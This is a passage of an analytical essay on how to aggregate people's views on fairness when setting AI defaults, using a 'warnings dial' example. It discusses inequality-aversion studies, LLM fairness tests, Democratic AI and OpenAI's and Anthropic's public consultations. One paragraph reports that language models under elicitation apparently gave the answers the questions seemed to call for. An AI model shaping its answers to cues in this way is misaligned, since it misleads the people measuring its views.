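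The number of answers a developer shows people can therefore determine which rule they seem to endorse. People who see two answers at a time may seem to support majority rule, even if most of them would choose a compromise from a list of three.

### Choosing between the sum and the product

Planners in that experiment had to guess how much each worker cared. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) told participants how much each group would benefit. The participants, American online workers, were asked to advise a health department on which of three proposals was the "best compromise" between three groups of equal size. The proposals cut waiting times, travel times or costs, or added years of life. Here is one of the cases, showing each group's average saving in dollars on a medical visit.

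| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal 2 has the highest utilitarian sum, and proposal 3 has the highest Nash welfare. The figures are gains from the current situation, which serves as the zero point needed to calculate Nash welfare.

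Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw an area chart, in which the proposal with the largest sum covers the most space, or a three-dimensional chart, in which the proposal with the largest product has the most volume. Each condition had 102 participants. The last column below covers cases where both rules favour the same proposal. Random guessing would give 33 per cent in every column.

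| Charts shown | Chose the Nash proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose correctly when the rules agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

People preferred Nash welfare to the sum by a wide margin in every condition. The preference was strongest with the area chart, which should have made the sum more appealing, so the charts probably didn't create it. Without charts, many people missed the better proposal even when both rules ranked it higher, which suggests they found the bare numbers hard to use.

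The results are stronger evidence against the sum than for the product (Nash welfare). Every outcome in these cases was 1, 51 or 101, so the sum and the product can disagree outright only when an even split of 51 each competes with a proposal that gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. Maximin picks the even split there, as the product does. Moore and colleagues report that people also preferred Nash welfare in cases where it disagreed with maximin. Such a conflict would arise between gains of 40, 90 and 90 and gains of 45 for everyone, where Nash welfare picks the first and maximin the second.

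They also compared Nash welfare with a sum that subtracts a penalty for gaps between groups. People preferred the Nash proposal whenever the two rules selected different proposals, but at some moderate penalties the rules always selected the same one. The results therefore don't show whether people judge proposals by the product of the groups' gains or by the sum minus a penalty for inequality. The phrase "best compromise" may also have steered people away from a proposal that leaves one group with almost nothing.

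Moore and colleagues gave the same cases to language models, with descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. When the two rules favoured different proposals, GPT-4 chose the Nash proposal 83 to 93 per cent of the time and never chose the one favoured by the sum. When both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it only 40 to 65 per cent of the time, and was clearly better than chance in just one of the four conditions. Claude 3 Opus behaved similarly. GPT-4 could do the arithmetic reasonably well when asked directly, so its mistakes came from how it interpreted "compromise". Testing these models only on cases where the rules disagreed would have overestimated how closely they matched people's judgement. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

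### How much weight the worst off get

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) estimated how much people dislike inequality. They asked a representative sample of 1,028 people in France which of two income distributions was less unequal, repeating the question for several pairs. Each distribution gave the incomes of five otherwise identical people. One pair was 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 thousand euros versus 3, 6, 10, 14 and 17 thousand. They based their estimates on the 448 people who recognised in all four test questions that equal incomes are the least unequal.

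They fitted two models to each person's answers. The first, the extended Gini function, weights people by their rank. The person in place i from the bottom in a group of n gets the weight

((n − i + 1)/n)^η − ((n − i)/n)^η.

The extended Gini function weights people by their income rank. If its parameter η is 1, everyone counts equally, and if η is 2, the weights are the standard Gini weights. With five people, the worst-off person's share of the weight is 1 − 0.8^η. The isoelastic function bases the weights on income levels instead of ranks. The extended Gini function fitted better for about 70 per cent of people.

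The median η was 2.23 with one fitting method and 2.04 with the other, both very close to the value that gives the ordinary Gini index. But η varied widely from person to person. The next table uses the first method's estimates and adds the warnings dial setting that each value of η would lead to.

| | η | Weight of the worst off of five people | Setting on the dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 1.31 | 25% | 3 |
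| Median | 2.23 | 39% | 5 |
| Upper quartile | 6.31 | 76% | 5.5 |

The middle half of respondents therefore ranges from people who would choose the dial setting that the utilitarian sum gives to people who would choose the one that maximin gives. A developer who reported only that the public's inequality aversion matches the Gini index would hide most of this disagreement.

Many people also reject the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, which the Gini index satisfies. Among the 448, 67 per cent of answers agreed that inequality falls when the richest person gives to the poorest. Only 39 per cent agreed when the transfer involved neither of them, as when incomes of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 become 2, 7, 10, 13 and 18. Here the poorest person gains nothing and falls further behind the next poorest. When Aymeric and Magdalou let each person's weights take any pattern, only 10 or 36 per cent of people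 had weights that always respected the principle, depending on the fitting method.

Their respondents judged which distribution was less unequal, not which was better. Someone can think a distribution is more equal without thinking that a government or a developer should choose it. The estimates also concern incomes, and people may view the distribution of welfare differently.

### Inequality in life satisfaction

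Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) asked about welfare more directly in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*. They gave 300 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of five lives, ranging from someone with close friends and a job they love to someone who is lonely and too ill to work. The median participant rated these lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction.

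Participants then imagined they were policymakers choosing between two policies. One would give everybody the same life, such as the one rated 6. The other would give a fraction p of people a worse life, such as the one rated 4, and everyone else a better one, such as the one rated 8. The researchers started with p at one half and lowered it step by step, as far as one in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy. Participants also made the same choices for themselves alone, framed as decisions about a risky medical treatment.

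If someone is indifferent between the policies when a fraction p of people lose, they weigh the loss (1 − p)/p times as heavily as the gain. A person who cared only about average life satisfaction would be indifferent at one half, where the ratio is 1. In choices between living states, the median participant refused the medical gamble at a risk of one in two and accepted it at one in five, which implies a ratio of about 2. As a policymaker, the median participant refused at one in five and accepted at one in ten, which implies a ratio of about 6.

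By comparison, if we treat the ratings as utilities, Nash welfare counts a fall from 6 to 4 only 1.4 times as much as a rise from 6 to 8. Counting the fall 6 times as much corresponds to an isoelastic function with inequality aversion a of about 5, which sets the warnings dial at 5.3.

In choices that didn't involve death, 87 per cent of participants were averse to inequality in society and 79 per cent to risk for themselves. People who avoided risk for themselves tended to avoid inequality too, but 73 per cent were more cautious as policymakers than when choosing for themselves. This is a difficulty for veil-of-ignorance arguments, which treat a choice for society as a gamble on which member of it you will be. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, so the task combined concern for others with self-interest.

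Aversion to inequality was unrelated to political views (correlation −0.05). In the French experiment, by contrast, people further to the left were more likely to say that a transfer from the richest to the poorest reduces inequality. Cooper and colleagues suggest that asking about life satisfaction may separate people's views from familiar arguments about money. The lack of information about who was currently doing well or badly may also have affected their participants' answers.

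The size of the aversion is less certain than its direction, because people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities. Cooper and colleagues calculated how much average life satisfaction people would give up, on the 10-point scale, to make everyone in the United Kingdom equally satisfied. Their four estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 1.8 points. A typical correction for this overweighting, which they had to extrapolate from an earlier experiment, lowered the estimates to between 0.3 and 0.7 points.

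They suggest that AI systems deciding for large populations should therefore be more cautious. That is plausible for decisions about health and survival, but harder to apply to an unwanted cautionary sentence, which doesn't lower anyone's quality of life from a 6 to a 4.

### Comparing the results

The experiments differed in their information and questions, but most participants departed from the utilitarian sum or majority rule in the same direction. Most of the Zurich planners would presumably pick 5 from a menu of settings 2, 5 and 9. The median French respondent's weights also give 5, Nash welfare gives 4.3, and the British participants' aversion to inequality gives about 5.3. All of these are well above 3, the setting that the sum and the median give.

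There is less support for going as far as maximin. Moore and colleagues' participants preferred Nash welfare to maximin, and Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred maximising the total to protecting the worst off. Most of the British participants would also accept a policy that made a small enough share of people worse off, which strict maximin forbids.

How much extra weight people give the worst off, beyond maximising the total, probably depends on the stakes. A last-choice job lasts about an hour, while a life rated 2 out of 10 is a disaster, so it would be strange to demand the same protection against both. None of the four studies asked about the default behaviour of an AI system. The job assignments may be the closest comparison for a default on warnings, because the harm to any one person is small, but a planner for five people doesn't have to consider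 a tiny minority among millions of users.

These results are evidence about what people would accept. A developer has to defend a default to users who would have chosen differently, and "most people who decide for others choose this kind of compromise" is a better defence than "our training method happened to produce it". But popularity doesn't show that a rule is right, because most people could be mistaken about what they owe to a minority. Their judgements also depend on how the options are presented, as the planners' switch from A to B showed.

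People may also approve of a rule's results without seeing how the rule would work in practice. The planners could take the workers' rankings as honest. Suppose a developer adopted a scoring rule with s at 0.7 for settings 2, 5 and 9. With honest rankings, setting 5 wins by 3.5 points to 3 for setting 2. If one of the three people who want few warnings falsely ranks setting 5 last, setting 5's score falls to 2.8 and setting 2 wins. If all three do so, setting 9 wins with 4.1 points, which is the worst result for all three. Someone who liked the compromise might not like a rule that rewards such lying.

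A developer who wanted to adopt the public's own rule would still have to combine people's different views about it. In the French data, the median η is about 2, which puts the dial at 5. A few people are extremely averse to inequality, which raises the mean η to 4.9 or 7.4, depending on the fitting method. Either mean puts the dial at 5.5.

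## Choosing a rule when people disagree about fair distribution

If people disagree about what is fair, a developer can't just adopt the public's view of fairness. The developer needs a rule to combine the different views, and people may disagree about that rule too. Settling that disagreement takes another rule, which people may also dispute. Philosophers call this kind of problem a regress.

### The regress on the dial

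Suppose the five people who share the warnings dial set their own wishes aside, and each names the rule they think fairest. Two name the utilitarian sum, which gives setting 3. Two name Gini welfare, which gives 5, and one names maximin, which gives 5.5. The median of these five recommendations is 5 and the mean is 4.3, so the developer must still choose between the median and the mean.

The five could try applying their own rules to the new disagreement. Each person's score would be 10 minus the distance between the final setting and the one they recommended. The total score is highest at 5, so the two who favour the sum now recommend 5. Gini welfare and maximin both give 4.25, halfway between the lowest and highest recommendations, so the other three now recommend that. They can then repeat the step with these new recommendations.

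| Round | The two who favour the sum | The two who favour Gini welfare | The one who favours maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| 4 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.44 |

From the second round on, the gap halves each time and the recommendations approach 4.5. In theory the regress never ends, but here further rounds soon make no practical difference. The recommendations approach 4.5 only because everybody compromises. If the two who favour the sum insisted on 3 in every round, the other three would move halfway towards them each time, and the dial would end up at 3. The scores also treat a step away from anyone's recommendation as equally bad, which is an interpersonal comparison of moral convictions.

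People may also vote on rules in their own interest. If they do, the people at 1, 2 and 3 would all prefer the sum, which picks setting 3, to Gini welfare, which picks 5. Setting 3 is the median, so any rule that picks it wins a majority vote against any rule that picks something else. The vote on rules therefore has the same outcome as the first vote on settings, with the people at 8 and 10 on the losing side both times.

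### Rules that would choose themselves

That vote was predictable because everyone knew what each rule would do for them. People who adopt a rule for many future decisions know much less about how it will affect them. In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson asked which rules a group in that position would keep if it used the rule itself to decide. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (Gafni, 2025) summarises and extends their work.

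In Barberà and Jackson's model, a group makes yes-or-no decisions, and a change needs a fixed number of votes, from a bare majority up to unanimity. People judge a rule by how often they expect to get their way. Suppose each of five people is equally likely to want or oppose any future change, independently of the others. Under simple majority, each gets their way 69 per cent of the time. If a change needs four votes, the figure falls to 62.5 per cent, so all five would vote to replace the four-vote rule with simple majority. Barberà and Jackson proved that when one rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule itself, only simple majority is stable.

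This result covers only rules that count everyone equally. Three of the five people could vote to exclude the other two, and three votes are enough to pass the change. The three would then get their way 75 per cent of the time instead of 69, while the excluded pair would drop to 50 per cent. Gafni proves that in this kind of setting, if unequal rules are possible and indifferent people may vote either way, only a dictatorship is sure to survive. Even if indifferent people always vote for the current rule, the only weighted voting rules that survive whatever people expect of the future are those in which no winning coalition needs more than two members.

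A group can protect itself by requiring more votes to change the rule than to make an ordinary decision. Gafni doubts that this helps much, because whoever controls ordinary decisions about budgets, appointments and emergencies can often make the higher requirement ineffective in practice.

Semih Koray studied a similar test in 2000 for rules that use rankings of several options. People rank the available rules by the results those rules would produce, and a rule passes if it always picks itself. The Borda rule fails, as the painkiller example shows. It picks B, while majority rule picks A, which three of the five people prefer. If the group uses the Borda rule to choose between just these two rules, majority rule wins by three votes to two. If a third rule that picks C is added, the Borda rule picks itself. Koray proved that among rules that treat all options alike and respect unanimity,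 only a dictatorship passes when there are three or more options.

Welfare functions avoid this result because they use more information than rankings. The utilitarian sum evaluates each rule by the total utility of its result, so it always selects itself. Nash welfare, Gini welfare and maximin select themselves for the same reason. The test therefore can't help a developer choose among them, and it favours dictatorship among rules that use only rankings. Selecting itself makes a rule stable, which is useful, but it is poor evidence that the rule is fair.

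### Choosing from behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to remove self-interest is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which member of the group they would be. Behind this veil of ignorance, nobody has a selfish reason to prefer one end of the scale to the other.

They may still differ in their attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about the expected number of points, like Harsanyi's observer, picks setting 3. A more cautious person, who maximises the expected logarithm of the points, picks 4.3, the same setting as Nash welfare. Someone who looks only at the worst case picks 5.5. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that Harsanyi's argument for equal weights assumes a risk-neutral chooser. If the five people have different attitudes to risk, they will disagree behind the veil too, and the developer will need a rule for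 combining those attitudes.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. The assistant could either help whoever was worst off or maximise the group's overall gain. People who didn't know their own position in the group chose to help the worst off more often than people who did. Their attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain their choices, and they mentioned fairness more often in their reasons. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position.

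This supports using the veil in practice, because a developer wants people to accept the result once they see how it affects them. But a choice between two principles doesn't measure how much extra weight people want to give the worst off. In the dial example, Nash welfare, Gini welfare and maximin all leave the person at 10 better off than the sum does, but each gives a different setting.

### Learning a welfare function from judgements

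A developer could infer a principle from people's decisions instead of asking them to name one. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, work out how many decisions this takes. They imagine a policymaker, such as a health official deciding when to close schools during the Covid-19 pandemic, who has a welfare function in mind but doesn't state it.

They assume the function belongs to the isoelastic family, with a weight for each person. Instead of the inequality aversion a, they use p = 1 − a, which is 1 for the utilitarian sum, 0 for Nash welfare and minus infinity for maximin.

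Suppose the policymaker compares a policy that gives two people utilities of 6 and 2 with one that gives them 4 and 3. The first has the higher sum, 8 against 7, but both have a product of 12, so they tie at p = 0. A policymaker who weights people equally and prefers the first policy has a p above 0, and one who prefers the second has a p below 0. Comparing pairs of policies that tie at other values of p narrows the range further.

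If the weights are known, the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people affected. If the weights have to be learned too, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. When the policymaker gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the bound on the number of comparisons is four times as high as with no mistakes. The learner also needs everyone's utilities under each policy, which Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to estimate.

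Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, speed up the process by choosing each question based on the previous answers, as someone guessing a number asks whether it is above or below the middle of the remaining range. Their version measures harms instead of benefits, so p runs from 1, where only the total harm matters, to infinity, where only the worst-affected group matters. The method needed about ten questions on average and never more than 25.

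Becquey and colleagues tested the elicitation method on four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4, using a disaster relief scenario. When the search started at the utilitarian end, all four models gave close to utilitarian results. When it started at the other end, the results tended to be more egalitarian. The researchers suspect that the models were giving the answers the questions seemed to call for. An elicitation method can therefore return a precise number for someone who has no settled view, so a developer should run it from several starting points before trusting the result.

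The more basic difficulty is that these methods learn one decision-maker's view. Zhong and colleagues distinguish the statistical task of learning preferences from the normative choice of how to combine them. Using a learned welfare function to make that choice requires first deciding whose judgements to learn from.

Suppose two of the five people judge like utilitarians (p = 1), two like supporters of Nash welfare (p = 0), and one like a supporter of maximin (p at minus infinity). The median p is 0, which puts the dial at 4.3. The mean p is minus infinity, so the maximin supporter alone determines the setting, which is 5.5. Averaging the five recommended settings gives about 4.0.

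A developer who pooled all five people's answers and fitted a single p to them would also be choosing among these compromises, perhaps without noticing. If the preferred policy on each question changes only once as p rises, the fitted p gets a person's answer wrong whenever that change falls between the fitted p and the person's own p. The median p therefore produces the fewest errors. A different measure of error could give a different compromise.

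### Asking a language model to be fair

Telling a capable model to be fair may not be enough to settle which rule it should use. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave ten division problems to four models from 2024 and compared their answers with people's answers from an earlier study. In one problem, three people must share three items and five units of money. The table shows what each item is worth to each person.

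| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Ben | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Chloe | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ana gets item 1, Ben gets item 2 and all the money, and Chloe gets item 3, each person ends up with 45. Fifty-five per cent of people proposed this division. It appeared in 8 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 2 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's or Llama 3's. The division isn't envy-free, because Chloe would rather have Ana's share than her own. Maximising the utilitarian sum would give Chloe items 1 and 3, which raises the total from 135 to 140 but leaves Ana with at most the money.

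In another problem, 33 per cent of people chose the only perfectly equal division. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. The models more often proposed divisions that were envy-free or economically efficient.

Some of the gap seems to arise because equal divisions are hard to find, since the answers changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a short menu of divisions. GPT-4o picked the equal division from the menu more than 60 per cent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70 per cent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it. The models' explanations suggest that, without a menu, they handed out items one at a time to whoever valued them highly.

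People's taste for equality isn't obviously the right standard either. In nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was wasteful, because another division would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. Gini and Nash welfare would both rank that other division higher. So wanting equal outcomes is different from giving extra weight to the worst off, and a developer who wants to match human judgements of fairness has to decide which to match.

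Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on randomly generated problems. They compared the models' divisions with the highest possible total welfare and with a weak standard of envy-freeness, under which each person must value their own share at least as much as anyone else's share with one item removed. The table gives average scores, where 100 per cent means that a division fully meets the standard.

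| Asked to divide fairly | Total welfare | Envy-freeness up to one item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm that maximises Nash welfare | 86% | 100% |

The models' allocations had six to eight points more total welfare than the Nash algorithm's but lost most of the protection against envy. Models often avoided envy in the first study, but its problems were different. Hosseini and Khanna used three to six items, and giving each person a favourite item often leaves nobody envious. Cookson and colleagues typically used 15 items for five people, and each person's valuations could add up to a different total. Giving each item to whoever values it most can then leave someone with very little. When there were only as many items as people, the models divided them more evenly.

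Wording also mattered. GPT-4o and Gemini met the envy standard more reliably when Cookson and colleagues presented it as a mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or sharing. Claude still favoured total welfare. The instructions also told the models to answer without reasoning, which probably hurt their performance, and newer models may be better at finding the divisions they aim for. Even then, an instruction to "be fair" would leave the choice of standard to the model's training, so a developer who cares about the result should name the standard.

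### Training a system to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, let people vote on the results, so that neither the researchers nor the model chose the principle. They tested this in a four-player investment game. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three all received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins each. Players chose how much to contribute to a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule determined each player's share.

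Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute both coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. Three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for payment | Rich player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins paid in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins paid in | 2.5 | 5.0 |

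Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, players can keep their own coins and still receive a share of the fund, so contributions fall over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the rich player little reason to contribute when the others have much less.

The researchers trained their own rule in a loop:

1. They recorded people playing the game and voting on rules.
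2. They trained neural networks to play and vote as those people did.
3. They used reinforcement learning to find a redistribution rule that won as many of the simulated players' votes as possible.
4. They tested the rule on new groups of people, added the new data, and repeated the process.

The resulting rule paid people mainly according to the share of their own coins they contributed, like the liberal egalitarian rule, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore reduced the initial inequality and punished free riding.

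Each human player tried two rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. A rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. This voting method is known as random dictatorship, but the researchers judged a rule's success by majority vote.

| Rival | Votes for the AI-designed rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
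| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees trained to win votes | 63.3% |

The AI-designed rule won most narrowly against the liberal egalitarian one, and did not win when inequality was greatest. It got 47.4 per cent of the vote in that case, which was not a reliable difference.

A rule could try to win votes by favouring the three poorer players at the expense of the one rich player. The rule trained on simulated selfish players did roughly this when the starting amounts were unequal, paying mostly the poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone earned less, and the rule lost the vote. The minority therefore had some protection in this game, because the majority needed its money.

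The people at 8 and 10 on the warnings dial have nothing comparable to withhold. A system trained to win their group's votes would choose setting 3. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour majorities over minorities in this way and suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective. Someone would then have to decide how strong those protections should be, which raises the same disagreement about fairness.

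### Negotiating standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that, instead of looking for a formula, the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate standards for it, and that developers train the system to follow those standards. They call this approach contractualist because a standard gets its authority from a fair agreement rather than from a calculation of what is best overall.

Negotiated standards treat stated preferences as evidence about what matters rather than as goals to satisfy. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers may give a fair estimate of users' enjoyment, but it ignores copyright holders' claim to their work. A negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Negotiation also doesn't depend on any developer being impartially benevolent, and people can discuss a short list of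 standards more easily than a formula for ranking every possible outcome.

Bargaining can do better than voting when people have several things to trade. Ana, Ben and Chloe each wanted warnings on a different topic, and taking the median on each topic left them with no warnings at all. If we measure how far each outcome is from a person's ideal by straight-line distance, all three would agree to have some warnings on every topic. But on a single dial, there is nothing to trade. If the current default is 3, any change makes at least three people worse off, so the default stays, even if it is unfair.

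Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate the objection that people may fail to agree. One of their replies is that a system can follow the standards people would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. But the predicted agreement depends on the theory of bargaining used. If failing to agree would leave everyone on the dial with no points, John Nash's solution is the same as Nash welfare and gives 4.3. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky's solution, which takes each person's gain as a share of the most they could have gained and makes the smallest share as large as possible, gives 5.5. A developer who simulates the negotiation therefore still has to choose between rules.

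Their other replies are stronger. When a system has little effect on third parties, as with most warnings about one's own painkillers, people don't need to agree on much more than the default, because each can use a system that suits them. People may also agree on a standard while disagreeing about the theory behind it. A utilitarian and a supporter of maximin could both accept that the assistant should mention a serious danger only once, in one sentence. Agreements like this don't settle which theory is right, but they reduce the number of cases in which a developer needs to know.

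### Whether aggregation avoids moral theory

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers cannot avoid making moral judgements by having an AI system follow the public's views. Some developers may find aggregation attractive because it seems to spare them these judgements, and Baum calls this reasoning the abstention justification. It fails because society has no single collective view to find, and the view that emerges depends on three decisions that the designers must make in advance.

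- Standing: whose views count. If the developer also consulted two relatives of vulnerable users, with ideal points at 8 and 9, the median setting would jump from 3 to 8.
- Measurement: how to find out what people think. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from this person's driving would go fast, and one that asked how people ought to drive would save energy. Similarly, someone might skip every warning and still say, when asked, that assistants should give them.
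- Aggregation: how to combine the views. On the dial, this choice alone moves the setting from 3 to 5.5.

Someone has to make these decisions before the process can start, so the process can't be used to make them. Baum compares this with women's suffrage in the United States. Women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them, so the existing rule about who could vote determined who could change it.

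Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum of the earlier paper), agree that aggregation moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. They add that a system may need a further rule to turn an overall assessment into a decision. Their example is a content moderator deciding whether to remove a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. The picture's historical importance and public availability are reasons to keep it, and the child's dignity is a reason not to. If an option needs at least two points in its favour, the moderator may keep the picture. If a single serious objection rules an option out, the moderator may neither keep the picture nor remove it, since removal suppresses a historical document.

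These arguments show that a developer can't abstain, but they are weaker support for the claim that aggregation is no better than building in the developer's own view. Baum accepts that consulting people makes designers impose their opinions less, but thinks the remaining choices matter so much that the difference may be small. For a warnings default, the difference seems worth having. If aggregation produces setting 5, a user who wanted 10 can see that the procedure counted their view, and can object to a particular part of it, such as who took part. They would have much less to argue with if the setting were 5 because someone at the company liked it.

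This also suggests a reasonable way to handle the regress. Someone has to stop it by choosing a rule without a further vote, but the choice can be public and open to revision. Baum and Slavkovik ask developers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them, and revise them when the challenges are good. For the dial, a developer could publish the rule it used, the people it consulted, and the settings the main alternative rules would have given.

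## Aggregation rules in use, and how they compare on real preference data

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published enough about their public consultations for an outsider to work out which aggregation rules they used. Each company changed rules during the process as it collected opinions, combined them, filtered the result and passed it to a committee or a model.

### OpenAI's survey and internal review

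OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts to which people could reasonably want different answers, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Three answers represented different opinions about how best to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.

The company compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model ranked the same four answers using the Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, such as political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

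That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much participants agreed with one another. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer in a pair, no ranking can agree with more than 60 per cent of them. The company had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the text of the Spec.

OpenAI then used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In the automatic method, a model suggested new wording, tested how the ranking model would apply it, and kept the suggestions that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. If agreement means the share of pairs that a person and the model put in the same order, the ideal ranking has the fewest pairwise disagreements in total across participants. This is the Kemeny rule, which always puts a Condorcet winner first, so the automatic method pulls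 the Spec towards majority opinion. In the other method, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic method had missed.

The study focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later work. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes, and risks that someone judging single prompts wouldn't see, such as mass political manipulation. The company adopted some changes, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't take the final wording back to participants. For the Spec as a whole, OpenAI says anyone at the company can propose a change, and that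 a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version.

The survey is therefore advisory, and staff have a veto. A company responsible for its models can hardly promise to adopt whatever 1,000 people prefer, but it can state its limits in advance. Suppose a developer announces that the warnings dial must stay between 4 and 6, and that it will choose the setting in this range closest to the median. The five people's median is 3, so the dial goes to 4, and nobody can gain by misreporting their preference. If staff instead set the limits after seeing the votes, participants can't tell whether a setting of 4 reflects a safety concern or the staff's own taste.

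### Scoring answers with the public's criteria

The survey also asked what a good answer should do or avoid. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned the replies into a dataset and a method for scoring answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could also write and rate their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Each criterion gets a weight:

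weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^¼.

An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. The following example uses invented ratings for the question about painkillers.

| Criterion | Ratings | Mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the dangerous dose clearly | 16 people give 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Use short sentences | 16 people give 1 | 1 | 2 |
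| Add a warning | Nine people give 8, seven give −8 | 1 | 2 |
| Give a poison helpline's number | One person gives 10 | 10 | 10 |

The fourth root of 16 is 2, so the first three means double. The highest possible total is 30. An answer that fails only the warning criterion scores 28/30, or 93 per cent, and so does an answer that fails only the short-sentence criterion. Both criteria have a mean of 1, although all 16 people care a great deal about the warning and nobody cares much about sentence length. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell that leaving out the warning would please seven people and upset nine. If one of the nine changed sides, the mean would be 0 and the warning wouldn't affect the score.

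The fourth root also gives little weight to how many people rate a criterion. One person's rating of 10 counts as much as ratings of 5 from 16 people, although those 16 ratings add up to 80. Participants never saw each other's written criteria, so only the writer rated each one and nobody else could vote against it. An effective way to influence the scores would be to write a criterion and rate it 10. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that their formula is the best, and they released the ratings partly so that others could try different methods.

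Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version, CoVal-core. With help from a language model, they reworded all the criteria as positive, merged duplicates, and kept up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. The remaining criteria count equally. This version removes conflicts by leaving out at least one side. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes requests to avoid religious commentary unless asked and to explain the Islamic context. The short list omits both, so its readers wouldn't know that participants disagreed. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample.

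To test the scores, they had 982 people rank three answers to each of up to 20 prompts. One was the answer that the original participants had ranked highest, and the other two were rewrites of it. They then ordered the answers by average position, which is the Borda rule, to get a crowd ranking. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, while the scores matched the crowd ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The second figure is a poor guide to how many people the scores satisfy, because if every pair split 60–40, the scores could match the crowd ranking perfectly and still contradict 40 per cent of people's choices.

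### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's experiment used a rule that gives smaller groups more protection. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults what principles a chatbot should follow, and trained a model on the result. They selected the principles as follows:

1. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's, choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.
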